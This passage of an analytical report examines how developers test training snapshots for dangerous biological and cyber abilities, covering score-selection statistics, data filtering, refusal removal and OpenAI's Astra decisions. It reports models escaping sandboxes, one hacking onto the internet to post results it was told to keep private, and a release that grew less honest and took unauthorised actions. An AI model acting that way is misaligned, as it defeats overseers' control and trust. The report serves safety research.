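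These experiments used fairly small models and deliberately suppressed their skills. A skill that fades during months of training on other subjects may be harder to recover, and the experiments don't show how much harder. Retraining also requires the parameters or a service that lets customers fine-tune the model. Ordinary users of a chat product have neither, but an attacker might steal the parameters. Anthropic thought a determined, highly sophisticated state attacker could have a significant chance of accessing Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards, for example through such a theft.

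Earlier snapshots can also be dangerous themselves. A thief might steal one from storage, and developers sometimes use one before training is finished. Anthropic made an early version of Mythos Preview available to its staff six weeks before it published the model's system card. A snapshot's own score therefore matters for decisions about security and internal use, even if the final model loses the ability.

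### How choosing the highest score inflates it

The highest of several noisy scores is usually too high, because the snapshot that comes top is often one that had good luck. Suppose that six snapshots all have a true score of 45%, that each measured score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 4 points, and that the threshold is 50%. If μ is the true score, σ the size of the error, T the threshold and n the number of snapshots, then

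P(at least one crosses) = 1 − Φ((T − μ) / σ)ⁿ

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x standard deviations above its mean. Here the threshold is 1.25 standard deviations above the true score, and Φ(1.25) is 0.894. A single snapshot therefore crosses about 11% of the time, while the chance that at least one of six crosses is 1 − 0.894⁶, or 49%.

The expected maximum also rises with the number of scores:

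| Number of scores | Expected highest score | Chance that at least one reaches 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 45.0% | 11% |
| 2 | 47.3% | 20% |
| 3 | 48.4% | 28% |
| 6 | 50.1% | 49% |
| 12 | 51.5% | 74% |

The last row uses the largest number of scores that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could have had on one test. A developer that tests more thoroughly will therefore report a higher score for the same model, and cross its own thresholds sooner, than a developer that tests only once.

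These figures assume independent errors, but snapshots usually attempt the same tasks. If the tasks happen to suit the model, all the scores go up together. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the expected maximum falls to 48.6% and the chance of a crossing to about 33%. With perfectly correlated errors, all six scores are identical, so choosing the highest adds no bias, but all six could still be 4 points too high or too low.

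Some of the differences between snapshots are also real. Suppose that true scores vary around 45% with a standard deviation of 3 points, and that measurement error has a standard deviation of 4 points. Real differences then account for 3² / (3² + 4²), or 36%, of the variance in measured scores. If the top snapshot scores 51%, the best estimate of its true score is 45 + 0.36 × 6, or about 47%. Developers could estimate the two kinds of variation by testing each snapshot more than once, on different tasks.

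On one of the long virus-acquisition tasks, Anthropic considers a score above 0.80 notable, and the highest score from any Claude Opus 5 snapshot was 0.802. If the standard error were only 0.02, five snapshots with a true score of 0.78 would have an expected maximum of 0.803. The result is therefore weak evidence that the model's true score was above 0.80. The second task gave a clearer result, 0.872, and Anthropic already applied the safeguards for this level of ability, so the 0.002 margin on the first task did not affect which safeguards were used.

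Comparisons between models can also mislead. On a set of virology questions with images, Anthropic reported 0.59 for Opus 5, again the highest across snapshots, and 0.56 for Mythos 5. Six weeks later, after updating the test software, it reported 0.55 for Opus 5 and 0.59 for Mythos 5, reversing their order. Anthropic did not consider the changes meaningful. The new software may explain them, but a score chosen because it was the highest also tends to fall on retesting.

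The bias can make a model look safer when it is compared with a model that had more snapshots tested. Anthropic decided which safeguards Claude Sonnet 4.6 needed by comparing it with the recently released Opus 4.6. Sonnet 4.6 scored at or below Opus 4.6 on the automated tests, but Anthropic had tested only one helpful-only snapshot of Sonnet 4.6 and several of Opus 4.6. If two models both had true scores of 45% and the developer tested three snapshots of one and six of the other, the first would appear 1.7 points weaker on average. The effect did no obvious harm in Sonnet 4.6's case, since both models got the same level of protection. A developer can avoid it by testing the same number and kinds of snapshots for both models.

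### What the highest score leaves out

The best scores in each area may come from different snapshots, so together they may describe a model that doesn't exist. Suppose snapshot A scores 60% on biology and 40% on hacking, while snapshot B scores 45% and 58%. The reported scores would be 60% and 58%, although neither snapshot did that well on both. This is a minor problem when each area has its own threshold. It matters more for automated AI research, where a model has to combine programming, planning and scientific judgement in one project. If three snapshots are each good at a different one of these skills, evaluators who combine their best scores may conclude that the model is a capable researcher when none of the snapshots could finish the project.

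The rule can also miss a dangerous ability. If a broken tool lowers every snapshot's score by 15 points, a model with a true score of 60% will look like the one in the example above, and the highest of six scores will be only about 50%. Testing more snapshots would not reveal the error, because it affects them all. Anthropic acknowledged finding oversights late in its testing of Mythos Preview that put it at risk of underestimating the model's abilities.

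A surprisingly low maximum can be a sign of such an error. On the test of designing DNA fragments that get past manufacturers' screening, Anthropic found that Mythos Preview did worse than both Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, even though it was much more capable overall and Anthropic was reporting its highest score from any snapshot. The model may have been worse at this task, but the tests may also have failed to show its full ability. Anthropic later said that differences on this test might not carry over to comparable real-world tasks. Testers should examine the transcripts in such cases before they treat the low score as reassuring.

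Helpful-only versions can still refuse some tasks. Anthropic found that the helpful-only versions of both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of biology tasks, but judged that this did not significantly affect its conclusions.

### When false alarms are worth accepting

A 49% false-alarm rate may still be acceptable if missing a dangerous model would be far worse. Suppose an unnecessary set of safeguards costs F and a missed threshold costs M. If p is the chance that the model is really above the threshold, adding safeguards has the lower expected cost when

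p > F / (F + M)

If missing a crossed threshold is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act whenever p, the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, is above 1/21, or about 5%. A highest score of 50.1% would then justify stronger safeguards even though the model is probably below the threshold.

A low maximum is strongly reassuring. If the true score were 50%, a single snapshot would fall below the threshold half the time, but all six would fall below it only 1.6% of the time. Testing the snapshots on the same tasks can correlate their errors. With a correlation of 0.5, the 1.6% rises to 14%, which removes much of the extra protection.

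A false alarm can lead a developer to apply misuse safeguards that stop legitimate scientists and security researchers from using the model. Anthropic said that its cyber safeguards for Claude Fable 5.1 would continue to block some benign or borderline uses because it had chosen a wider safety margin. One more false alarm does almost no harm when the developer already has the relevant safeguards in place, as Anthropic did for known biological weapons with Opus 5, but it does much more when it would stop a training run or delay a release.

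Frequent false alarms may also lead decision-makers to dismiss correct ones. If a model clearly below a threshold crosses the alarm level half the time, they will learn to look for reasons to dismiss the result.

### Alternatives

A developer could use only the final model's score, average the scores of several late snapshots, or add a margin for error to that average. It could also treat a high score as a reason to test again. The table compares these methods using the same independent errors of 4 points and the same threshold of 50%. It assumes all six snapshots have the same true score, either 45%, in which case any alarm is false, or 52%, in which case failing to raise an alarm is a miss.

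| Method | False alarms at 45% | Misses at 52% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final model only | 11% | 31% |
| Highest of six | 49% | 0.1% |
| Average of six | 0.1% | 11% |
| Average of six, with an upper confidence bound | 8% | 0.2% |
| Highest of six, then a larger retest with an upper confidence bound | 10% | 0.5% |

The upper bound is the measured score plus 1.645 standard errors, and the developer raises the alarm if the bound reaches 50%. The average of six scores has a standard error of 1.6 points, so the alarm goes off when the average is at least 47.3%. This method misses almost as few dangerous models as the highest-score rule and raises about a sixth as many false alarms. If the errors are correlated, the average is less precise and the developer has to add a larger margin.

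Averaging works so well in the table because the six snapshots are equally able. If one had a true score of 52% and the other five had 45%, the highest-score rule would raise the alarm 82% of the time, compared with 24% for the bound on the average. Whether the developer should want that alarm depends on whether the ability can be recovered from the final model, so the choice between the two methods depends on training as well as statistics.

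Retesting is the best way to check whether the top snapshot is really stronger. In the last row of the table, the developer responds to any score of 50% or more by retesting the top snapshot on four times as many tasks, all of them new, which halves the standard error to 2 points. The developer cancels the alarm only if the upper bound from the second test is below 50%. Reusing the first score, or averaging it into the second, would include the luck that put the snapshot on top.

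Creating new biology tasks takes a lot of work. Anthropic's RNA sequence design test uses unpublished data and compares models with 57 human participants, so a new version might need new data and another human comparison. Repeating the old tasks would take less work, but it couldn't show whether those tasks happened to suit that snapshot.

If the earlier snapshot keeps its lead on the fresh tasks, the developer can test the argument for the rule by giving the final model a small amount of further training and seeing whether the ability returns. If it returns quickly, that would justify using the earlier snapshot's score for the release decision. Failure to restore the ability would be weaker evidence against using that score, since someone else might find a better way to restore it.

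## How biological and cyber abilities change during training

The way these abilities usually develop partly determines how seriously to take a high score from an earlier snapshot. The score probably still applies to the finished model if the model learns most of its biology in pretraining and rarely loses it, but it may not if skills appear and disappear between stages.

No developer appears to have published a series of biology or hacking results from a frontier model's training that would settle how these abilities change. The closest public record for hacking is AISI's comparison of two Claude Mythos Preview snapshots. Most of the other evidence comes from open models, many of them far weaker than the systems developers worry about.

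### Pretraining

The open model families Pythia and OLMo include snapshots from throughout pretraining, so anyone can study how the models' skills developed. The obvious test for biology is WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could contribute to biological weapons. Random guessing scores 25%. Nobody seems to have published WMDP-Bio scores for a full series of Pythia or OLMo snapshots.

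The public WMDP questions are meant to be safe to publish, so they stand in for more dangerous knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) held back 122 questions as too sensitive and reports similar scores on the private and public questions. This is decent evidence that the public set is a fair substitute, although it comes from only two models.

Guessing is a bigger problem. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and that three different models could all answer 405 of the questions from the options alone. They dropped these and kept the other 868 as a "robust" set. As a further check, they used a format in which the model never sees the options together. They measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately and counted the most probable one as its choice, so the model also had no opportunity to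 refuse.

The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Each model read 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion more in a final "annealing" stage, which had a larger share of scientific papers and of questions with answers. The model card, EleutherAI's *deep ignorance unfiltered*, gives scores from the end of each stage. The paper also tested two other open models before and after the fine-tuning that turned them into assistants. Together they give three short trajectories of two points each:

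| Model | Change between the two snapshots | Robust multiple choice | Options shown separately |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deep Ignorance, unfiltered | Annealing | 38.3% → 43.0% | 36.1% → 36.3% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Training as an assistant | 58.3% → 56.5% | 42.9% → 45.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Training as an assistant | 52.4% → 53.7% | 36.2% → 38.1% |

With this many questions, the unpaired standard error of each difference is a little over 2 points, so only the 4.7-point gain from annealing is even barely distinguishable from noise.

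Even that gain may not be new knowledge of biology. The annealing data included billions of tokens of instructions and exam-style questions, so the model may have just become better at multiple choice. The score with the options shown separately hardly moved, which supports this explanation. But models that had seen little dangerous biology gained only about 2 points on the robust set in the same stage, and exam practice alone should have helped them about as much as the unfiltered model. The differences are too small, given the noise, to say how much of the gain came from exam practice and how much from new knowledge.

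Training the models as assistants made no clear difference, as we would expect if most factual knowledge comes from pretraining. But these are small models answering short factual questions, so the result may not hold for long tasks such as planning an experiment.

A researcher could fill in much of the missing curve by testing the snapshots EleutherAI has released, 101 from pretraining and 11 from annealing. On the robust questions, the unfiltered model presumably started near 25% and reached 38% by the end of pretraining. Each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so a plot of all 101 pretraining snapshots could show whether the rise was early, late or steady, but not whether it included a jump of a point or two.

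The same exercise would be less useful with a frontier model, because WMDP-Bio is nearly saturated. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives scores between 78% and 86% for four recent open models, and the shortcut questions probably inflate these scores.

### What filtering removed, and what later training restored

Deep Ignorance also shows how much depends on the training data. O'Brien and colleagues trained otherwise identical models on text from which they had removed documents about dual-use biology, meaning biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. Their stronger filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list of about 6,000, which came to 8.4% of the pretraining documents. The fully trained models compare as follows:

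| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WMDP-Bio, robust multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% |
| WMDP-Bio, options shown separately | 36.3% | 24.4% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 44.9% | 43.2% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% |

Since the models differed only in their data, the filter almost certainly caused the drop in biology performance. When the options were shown separately, the filtered model did no better than chance. On multiple choice, it stayed about 10 points above chance, perhaps because it could still rule out implausible options.

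The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of papers on the filtered subjects, about 0.06% as much text as the original training. All the models' scores rose, but according to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a summary of the paper, the filtered models were still noticeably worse than the unfiltered baseline. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles restored nothing in the filtered models, but it quickly undid "circuit breaking", a method that scrambles a finished model's processing of harmful subjects.

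The dangerous knowledge did not return by accident, but deliberate training restored some of it. The paper notes that 305 million tokens is a fairly small amount, and that an attacker who can fine-tune a model could probably train it for longer. The researchers expect good training material to be harder to get than computing power.

The filtered models could still use information given to them in the prompt. In a further test of 1,000 questions, they scored close to chance from memory but came close to the unfiltered baseline when the prompt included the summary of the relevant paper. A snapshot that scores badly from memory may therefore do much better once it can search the literature. This may matter less for uplift than it seems, since a person with the same search tool could find the paper without the model.

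A developer might also put the filtered knowledge back, for example to make a version for trusted biologists. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that filtering achieves most of its effect early in training. It suggests that a developer could train dual-use material back into a filtered model fairly efficiently, but that an attacker would find this quite expensive. The retrained version would need its own tests, because no earlier snapshot in the run would have shown its ability.

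### Reinforcement learning and biology

The best public example of biology scores changing during reinforcement learning comes from OpenAI. In August 2025 the company was preparing to release gpt-oss-120b, a model whose parameters anyone can download, and wanted to know how dangerous an attacker could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) gave a near-final snapshot of the model further reinforcement learning, aimed at biology in one run and at hacking in another. They assumed an attacker with skilled staff and millions of dollars for computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

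Scores on many of the biology tests rose substantially during the run. The paper plots scores against training steps for one test, in which the model writes long answers to questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The starting snapshot refused most of the questions, but by the end of the run the model had passed the expert baseline of about 20%.

Part of that climb was the model ceasing to refuse. If a is the share of questions the model answers and q is its average score on those answers, then

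score = a × q

As an invented example, suppose the model at first answers 5% of the questions, with an average score of 20% on those, and refuses the rest. By the end of training it answers all of them and averages 26%. Its overall score rises from 1% to 26%, and an attacker would benefit from the whole gain of 25 points. Only 6 of those points are better biology, because a helpful-only version of the starting snapshot would have scored 20%. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement they saw in biology to the end of refusals and to the use of a web browser.

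The researchers compared the result with OpenAI's own o3, which the company had judged to be below its High threshold, and with three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking:

| Biology test | Further-trained gpt-oss against o3 | Against open models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hard-to-find practical knowledge | 1 point higher | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published protocols | Lower | Slightly higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
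| Long answers on creating a threat | Lower | Within noise of all three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Lower | Significantly higher |
| Four outside tests from SecureBio, on average | About the same | About 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing |

The comparison with other open models probably overstates gpt-oss's relative ability, since none of the others got the same extra training. Even after training aimed at improving how it debugs laboratory protocols, gpt-oss did not reach the expert baseline on that task. Reinforcement learning can therefore raise some biology scores substantially while leaving others below expert level.

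OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's pretraining, but did not do this for o4-mini, a model with similar general ability. In the study, after both models were trained to stop refusing, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would suggest. Halving the data apparently made little difference, whereas removing nearly all of it made a large difference in the Deep Ignorance models. A plausible reason is that important facts appear in many documents, so a model trained on half of them still encounters most of the facts. This is only a guess, because the two studies used very different models and tests.

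### Why hacking scores moved separately

The hacking run had much less effect. On the hardest set of challenges, written for professional competitions, the score rose slightly but stayed within the confidence interval of the original model's score. In five simulated networks, every model scored zero unless the testers gave it hints. No version of gpt-oss scored higher than o3.

Wallace and colleagues attribute the contrast to how little the training could add to the model's hacking ability. The original model never refused the hacking tasks, so training could not improve its results by removing refusals. Access to a browser also helped little, since the model did not try to browse in 74% of attempts and found something helpful in only 4%. Most failures came from misjudging how long commands would take, mishandling tools and abandoning promising approaches too early, which have little to do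 with security. The model had already been trained extensively to work independently on long tasks, and a few hundred hacking challenges did not fix those habits.

The same snapshot can also solve more challenges if it is given more attempts. The researchers estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably could not.

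In this run, one set of methods added little to one model's abilities. The researchers list several reasons why the methods may not have brought out the model's full ability. For example, the training challenges covered cryptography well but included no newly discovered flaws in real software. More elaborate software for coordinating the model's work might also have helped.

If general weaknesses hold back a model's hacking, general improvements should raise it. Anthropic says it did not train Claude Opus 5 specifically for cyber tasks and that the model's skill at them probably reflects general gains. That is plausible, because finding a flaw in a program uses many of the same skills as fixing one. Opus 5 could still have learned about security during training, since pretraining text contains plenty of material on hacking and ordinary programming tasks often involve security bugs.

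Anthropic could test its explanation with data it probably has. If hacking scores rose in step with scores for programming and long tasks across the snapshots of Opus 5, the general explanation would look strong. If hacking scores jumped while the others stayed flat, the cause would have to be more specific. Either way, a developer can't skip hacking tests just because it added no hacking data.

Biological knowledge will probably appear earlier in training than hacking ability. Factual recall depends heavily on the pretraining text, as the filtering experiments show, so much of it should be present in early snapshots. Carrying out a long attack on a network depends more on planning and tool use, which developers train later. If so, biology questions are worth asking early in a run, but a low hacking score then is weak evidence about the finished model. Performance on biology tasks that involve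 tools and many steps should improve later, more like performance on hacking tasks. No published results that track a frontier model through training confirm any of this.

### Losses and changes in refusal

Later training can also lower a score. This happened during the annealing stage of the Deep Ignorance models, though not on a biology test. On LAMBADA, a test in which the model has to supply the last word of a passage, the unfiltered model fell from 63% to 47% during annealing, while its general knowledge score rose by 2 points. LAMBADA scores also fell by between 7 and 14 points in four runs with filtered data, so the drop is unlikely to be chance.

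The models kept some of the skill after annealing. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned two of them on about 36 million tokens of multiple-choice material, their LAMBADA scores rose by about 10 and 8 points. This small amount of further training recovered much of what the models had lost during annealing, and it might do the same for a biology skill that faded late in a run.

Changes in refusal can produce rises and falls of their own. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested twelve snapshots of OLMo 3 7B, from the pretrained base through several later stages. Few published series have as many points, but this one measures propensity (what a model tends to do) instead of ability. One branch of the run became an ordinary assistant, called Instruct, and another learned to reason at length, called Think. The table gives the share of unsafe answers on two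 tests of harmful requests:

| Snapshot | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after fine-tuning on examples | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, after reinforcement learning | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after fine-tuning on examples | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 15.3% |

Between the two later stages, both branches went through preference training, in which the model learns to favour the better of two answers, and their rates of unsafe answers rose. Reinforcement learning then lowered the rates on SORRY-Bench, but the Instruct branch never returned to its lowest level. According to the paper, the higher rates in the Think branch may not come from the reasoning training itself, because the two branches had different data and aims.

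If a biology test counts refusals as failures, a shift like the Instruct branch's doubled rate on AILuminate would look like a gain in ability.

Hazardous knowledge and refusal also change separately from one release to the next. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve commercial models released over 41 months. Knowledge of hazardous chemistry and biology rose within every model family, but the trend in resistance to persistent attempts to bypass refusals differed between families. When models did comply, their answers became no less severe. Because the study tested only finished products, it can't show at which stage of training the models gained the knowledge.

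### Whether early snapshots predict later ones

A developer would like to know in the middle of a run what the finished model will be able to do. The simplest method is to extend the line through the scores so far, and the Deep Ignorance models show how this can go wrong at a change of stage. Assume that the unfiltered model began pretraining at 25%, the level of guessing. It then gained 13.3 points on the robust questions over 500 billion tokens, or about 1.3 points per 50 billion. With the options shown separately, it gained 11.1 points, or 1.1 per 50 billion. The annealing stage was 50 billion tokens long, so the forecasts and results are:

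| WMDP-Bio format | Gain forecast from pretraining | Actual gain in annealing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robust multiple choice | 1.3 points | 4.7 points |
| Options shown separately | 1.1 points | 0.3 points |

The forecast was too low in one format and too high in the other, although both use largely the same questions. Neither error is much larger than the noise, so they illustrate the problem but are weak evidence of its size. Forecasting from pretraining is still difficult, because a trend line fitted to pretraining results doesn't account for the data or training method the developer will use next.

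In 2024, Snell and colleagues proposed a way to predict when an ability will appear as models are scaled up. They fine-tuned small models on a task the models could not yet do well, and found that this made the ability appear at a smaller scale than it otherwise would. By varying the amount of fine-tuning data, they could estimate the scale at which the ability would appear without fine-tuning. In some cases they correctly predicted whether models trained with up to four times as much compute would have it. They used standard language and mathematics tests, and compute often grows by much more than a factor of four between frontier models.

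The method suits snapshot testing fairly well. For example, a developer could fine-tune an early snapshot on harmless laboratory problems and see whether it suddenly did well. That would suggest the ability is close, but a poor result would be harder to interpret, for the same reason that a failed attempt to restore a lost ability is hard to interpret.

Signs inside the model might give earlier warning than test scores. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) looked for such a sign in snapshots of Pythia and OLMo models. It studied simple copying, measured by how much better a model predicts a random sequence the second time it appears. Researchers already knew that a component that attends to the previous token tends to form before a model can copy.

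In the Pythia models, the copying score was almost zero (0.02) after about 1 billion tokens, while the measure of the component had already risen to about ten times its starting level. The copying score rose to 9.7 by the next snapshot tested, so tracking only that score would have given no warning of the increase.

The length of the warning varied widely. In the first OLMo model, the component was in place at 8 billion tokens and the ability at 12 billion. In OLMo 2, the component was in place at 1 billion tokens and the ability at 21 billion. These figures are approximate because of the gaps between public snapshots, but if the ability can take anywhere from 1.5 to 21 times as many tokens as the component, seeing the component form gives developers little idea of when to act. Also, no component is publicly known to form reliably before a model learns to plan an experiment or break into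 a network. Those abilities draw on many skills, so there may be no single component to look for.

Forecasts from smaller runs can also be wrong. When Heineman and colleagues used small models to choose between two training datasets, the choice was wrong about three times in ten. To compare a model with a threshold, a developer needs to predict its score, which is harder than predicting which of two models will be better. Experiments by Zhao and colleagues also suggest that a small run may miss an ability that the full run acquires by luck.

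Developers could at least measure how far off their forecasts are. Before testing each snapshot, staff would write down the score they expected based on the earlier ones. Suppose that during one run, three scores came out 2, 6 and 3 points above their forecasts and a fourth came out 1 point below. If the forecast for the finished model is 44% and the threshold is 50%, a repeat of the worst miss would put the model exactly at the threshold, so the forecast offers little reassurance. Misses at the start of a new stage of training deserve the most attention, because the trend in earlier scores is least likely to continue there.

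## What developers decide from snapshot results

A worrying result from a snapshot can lead a developer to fix a test, start work on safeguards, limit how its own staff use the model, interrupt training or hold back a release. Developers have announced decisions of all five kinds but published much less about the results behind them. Several of the most drastic decisions were based on how a model behaved and had little to do with how capable it was.

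### Repairing the tests

Early snapshots let a developer find out that a test no longer works while there is still time to fix it. Anthropic did this when it adapted its tests to extended thinking in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For example, long reasoning may hit a length limit that never affected earlier models, and testers would then record a failure unrelated to the model's ability.

OpenAI replaced a test while assessing GPT-6 Astra, a model it was developing in the summer of 2026. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, and OpenAI worried that some of those flaws were in the model's training data. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company built a new version from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The new version had no earlier results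 for comparison, so OpenAI also ran it on its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra succeeded far more often than Sol and needed much less output.

### Preparing safeguards

In the Claude 3.7 Sonnet system card of February 2025, Anthropic warned that its next model had a substantial probability of needing ASL-3 safeguards. ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) is the company's set of protections against theft of a model's parameters and against use of the model for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Three months later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 because it could no longer rule out that the model was above the capability threshold for these protections, although it had not established that it was. Claude Sonnet 4, released the same day, stayed at the lower level.

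The warning was useful because the safeguards were ready when the model was, but it is weak evidence that Anthropic can forecast dangerous abilities. It was a single prediction with no number, and the outcome was not independent of it. A company that has built the safeguards can apply them to a borderline model with little extra work, whereas an unprepared company has a strong incentive to conclude that the model is below the threshold.

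OpenAI prepared in a similar way in June 2025, when its models were approaching the High threshold for biology. It announced plans for stronger safeguards, more testing and work with outside experts.

In February 2026, Anthropic decided to release Claude Opus 4.6 under ASL-3. It based the decision on the abilities of the release candidates and on trends it had observed during training, but it did not publish the trends or say how much weight it gave them. The previous Opus model already had ASL-3 protection, so a rising trend would have mattered mainly if it had pointed towards the next level.

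### Restricting internal use

A developer's staff often use a model well before the public does, and they can connect it to more systems and data. At OpenAI, employees may give an internal model access to the wider internet and the company's Slack messages, code and computing infrastructure, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The versions researchers use may also lack the public version's safeguards. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* raises the possibility that a malicious employee could use such a version to organise a cyberattack.

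OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes how the company withdrew a model it had trained to work on long tasks from limited internal use, after staff saw new kinds of failure that its tests before deployment had missed. In one case, Transformer reports, the model ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code.

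OpenAI wrote new tests based on these failures. It also added a monitor that reviews a whole session for signs that the model is getting round a restriction, and that can pause the work. The company checked the monitor by replaying some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, then let staff use the model again.

Here the decision to restrict access was based on watching people use the model, and the improved tests came afterwards. A developer could still run those tests on stored snapshots to find out when in training the behaviour began.

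### Interrupting training: GPT-6 Astra

Astra is the best-documented case of capability tests slowing a model's development. A few weeks before the test results came in, other OpenAI models had broken out of a hacking test and into the systems of the company Hugging Face. Astra was not involved in that breach, but OpenAI was responding to the breach and the test results at the same time.

On 7 August 2026, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It had reached this conclusion the night before, from tests over the previous few days and the judgement of experts. A model meets the Critical definition if it satisfies either of two conditions:

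- Without human help, it can find unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks.
- Given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish.

According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI paused all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It would also slow the model's development until the right safeguards were in place, as its framework requires.

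On 18 August, a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI had also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and was doing smaller runs to study the model's behaviour and check the safeguards. It restarted the large run on 28 August and declared on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level.

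The company's posts give these causes for its decisions:

| Decision | Cause |
| --- | --- |
| Pause research runs in which models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Hugging Face breach |
| Pause reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models meant for release, including some of Astra's training | Mainly the Hugging Face breach |
| Pause Astra work that fell short of the new security requirements | Astra's test results |
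| Monitor all use of Astra with tools, beyond training and testing | Astra's test results |
| Hold the largest run until 28 August | Both, along with a wish for more evidence about the model's behaviour |
| Limit access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities after release | Astra's test results |

The two-week pause is the hardest to attribute. In August OpenAI said it was part of the response to both events, but in September the company said it followed the Hugging Face breach. If the pause began when OpenAI disclosed the breach on 21 July, it ended before the company had the Astra result. The capability tests therefore clearly explain the restrictions on Astra, but only partly explain the wider slowdown in training.

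OpenAI published some of the evidence for its September decision. In expert-led tests, Astra built an attack that escaped a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web file. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary account full control. The definition refers to *many* well-protected systems, and these examples cover only a few, so the company must have relied partly on judgement or on unpublished results. That seems reasonable, because missing a dangerous model would be much worse than restricting a safe one.

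OpenAI compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, but not with earlier snapshots of Astra, so outsiders can't tell whether its hacking ability jumped shortly before 7 August or had been rising for months. If it had risen steadily, OpenAI could have moved its workloads to more secure systems before the result forced it to pause them.

OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much computation as the monitored models used to produce their output. It also reported that the new security standards caused great expense and delays to research.

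### Withholding a release

When OpenAI was ready to release Astra, it planned to let only a small group of testers use the model for advanced security work at first. Later in September, it scrapped the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. The *Wall Street Journal*, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reported that the new model had become less honest about what it had done and more willing to take steps that the user had not authorised. Both changes concern propensity, so the decision is not an example of a developer withholding a model because of a dangerous ability.

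OpenAI hopes to put the same base model through further reinforcement learning, which stored snapshots make possible without repeating pretraining.

### Reviews between stages, and safety cases for training

OpenAI's November 2026 account of its safety process divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move. During research, OpenAI relies heavily on containment, and it now keeps the training environments of its most capable models off the live internet. Once staff can connect the model to real systems, the company depends more on the model's own behaviour and on monitoring. At release, it also has to stop outsiders from misusing the model.

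A snapshot that is safe in a sealed environment may be dangerous with access to the company's code, so it makes sense to review each move separately. But a long reinforcement learning run can happen entirely within the research stage, so the model may improve a great deal before anyone proposes to move it.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, addresses that gap. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The aviation and nuclear industries use safety cases, and OpenAI calls matching their rigour an aspiration.

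Under the proposal, according to a Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone else on the team writes a dissent report on weaknesses in the case, and the people in charge of the run must answer it. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. The company must also be ready to pause every affected run if a newly discovered problem, such as a security flaw, undermines the case. OpenAI said it was already putting these practices in place.

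A safety case for continuing training is harder to write than one for release, because it must cover snapshots that do not exist yet. It has to combine tests of the latest snapshot with a forecast of what further training will add. Such forecasts are least reliable when the training method or data changes, which is also when a developer most needs a new case. One remedy would be to have each case expire under preset conditions, such as when the model's score on a set of hacking tasks passes 40% or after a fixed amount of further computation, whichever comes first.

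The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. A model probably learns most of its factual biology before that stage, so developers should test the last pretraining snapshot for dangerous capabilities and include the results in their case for starting reinforcement learning.

### The danger of the tests themselves

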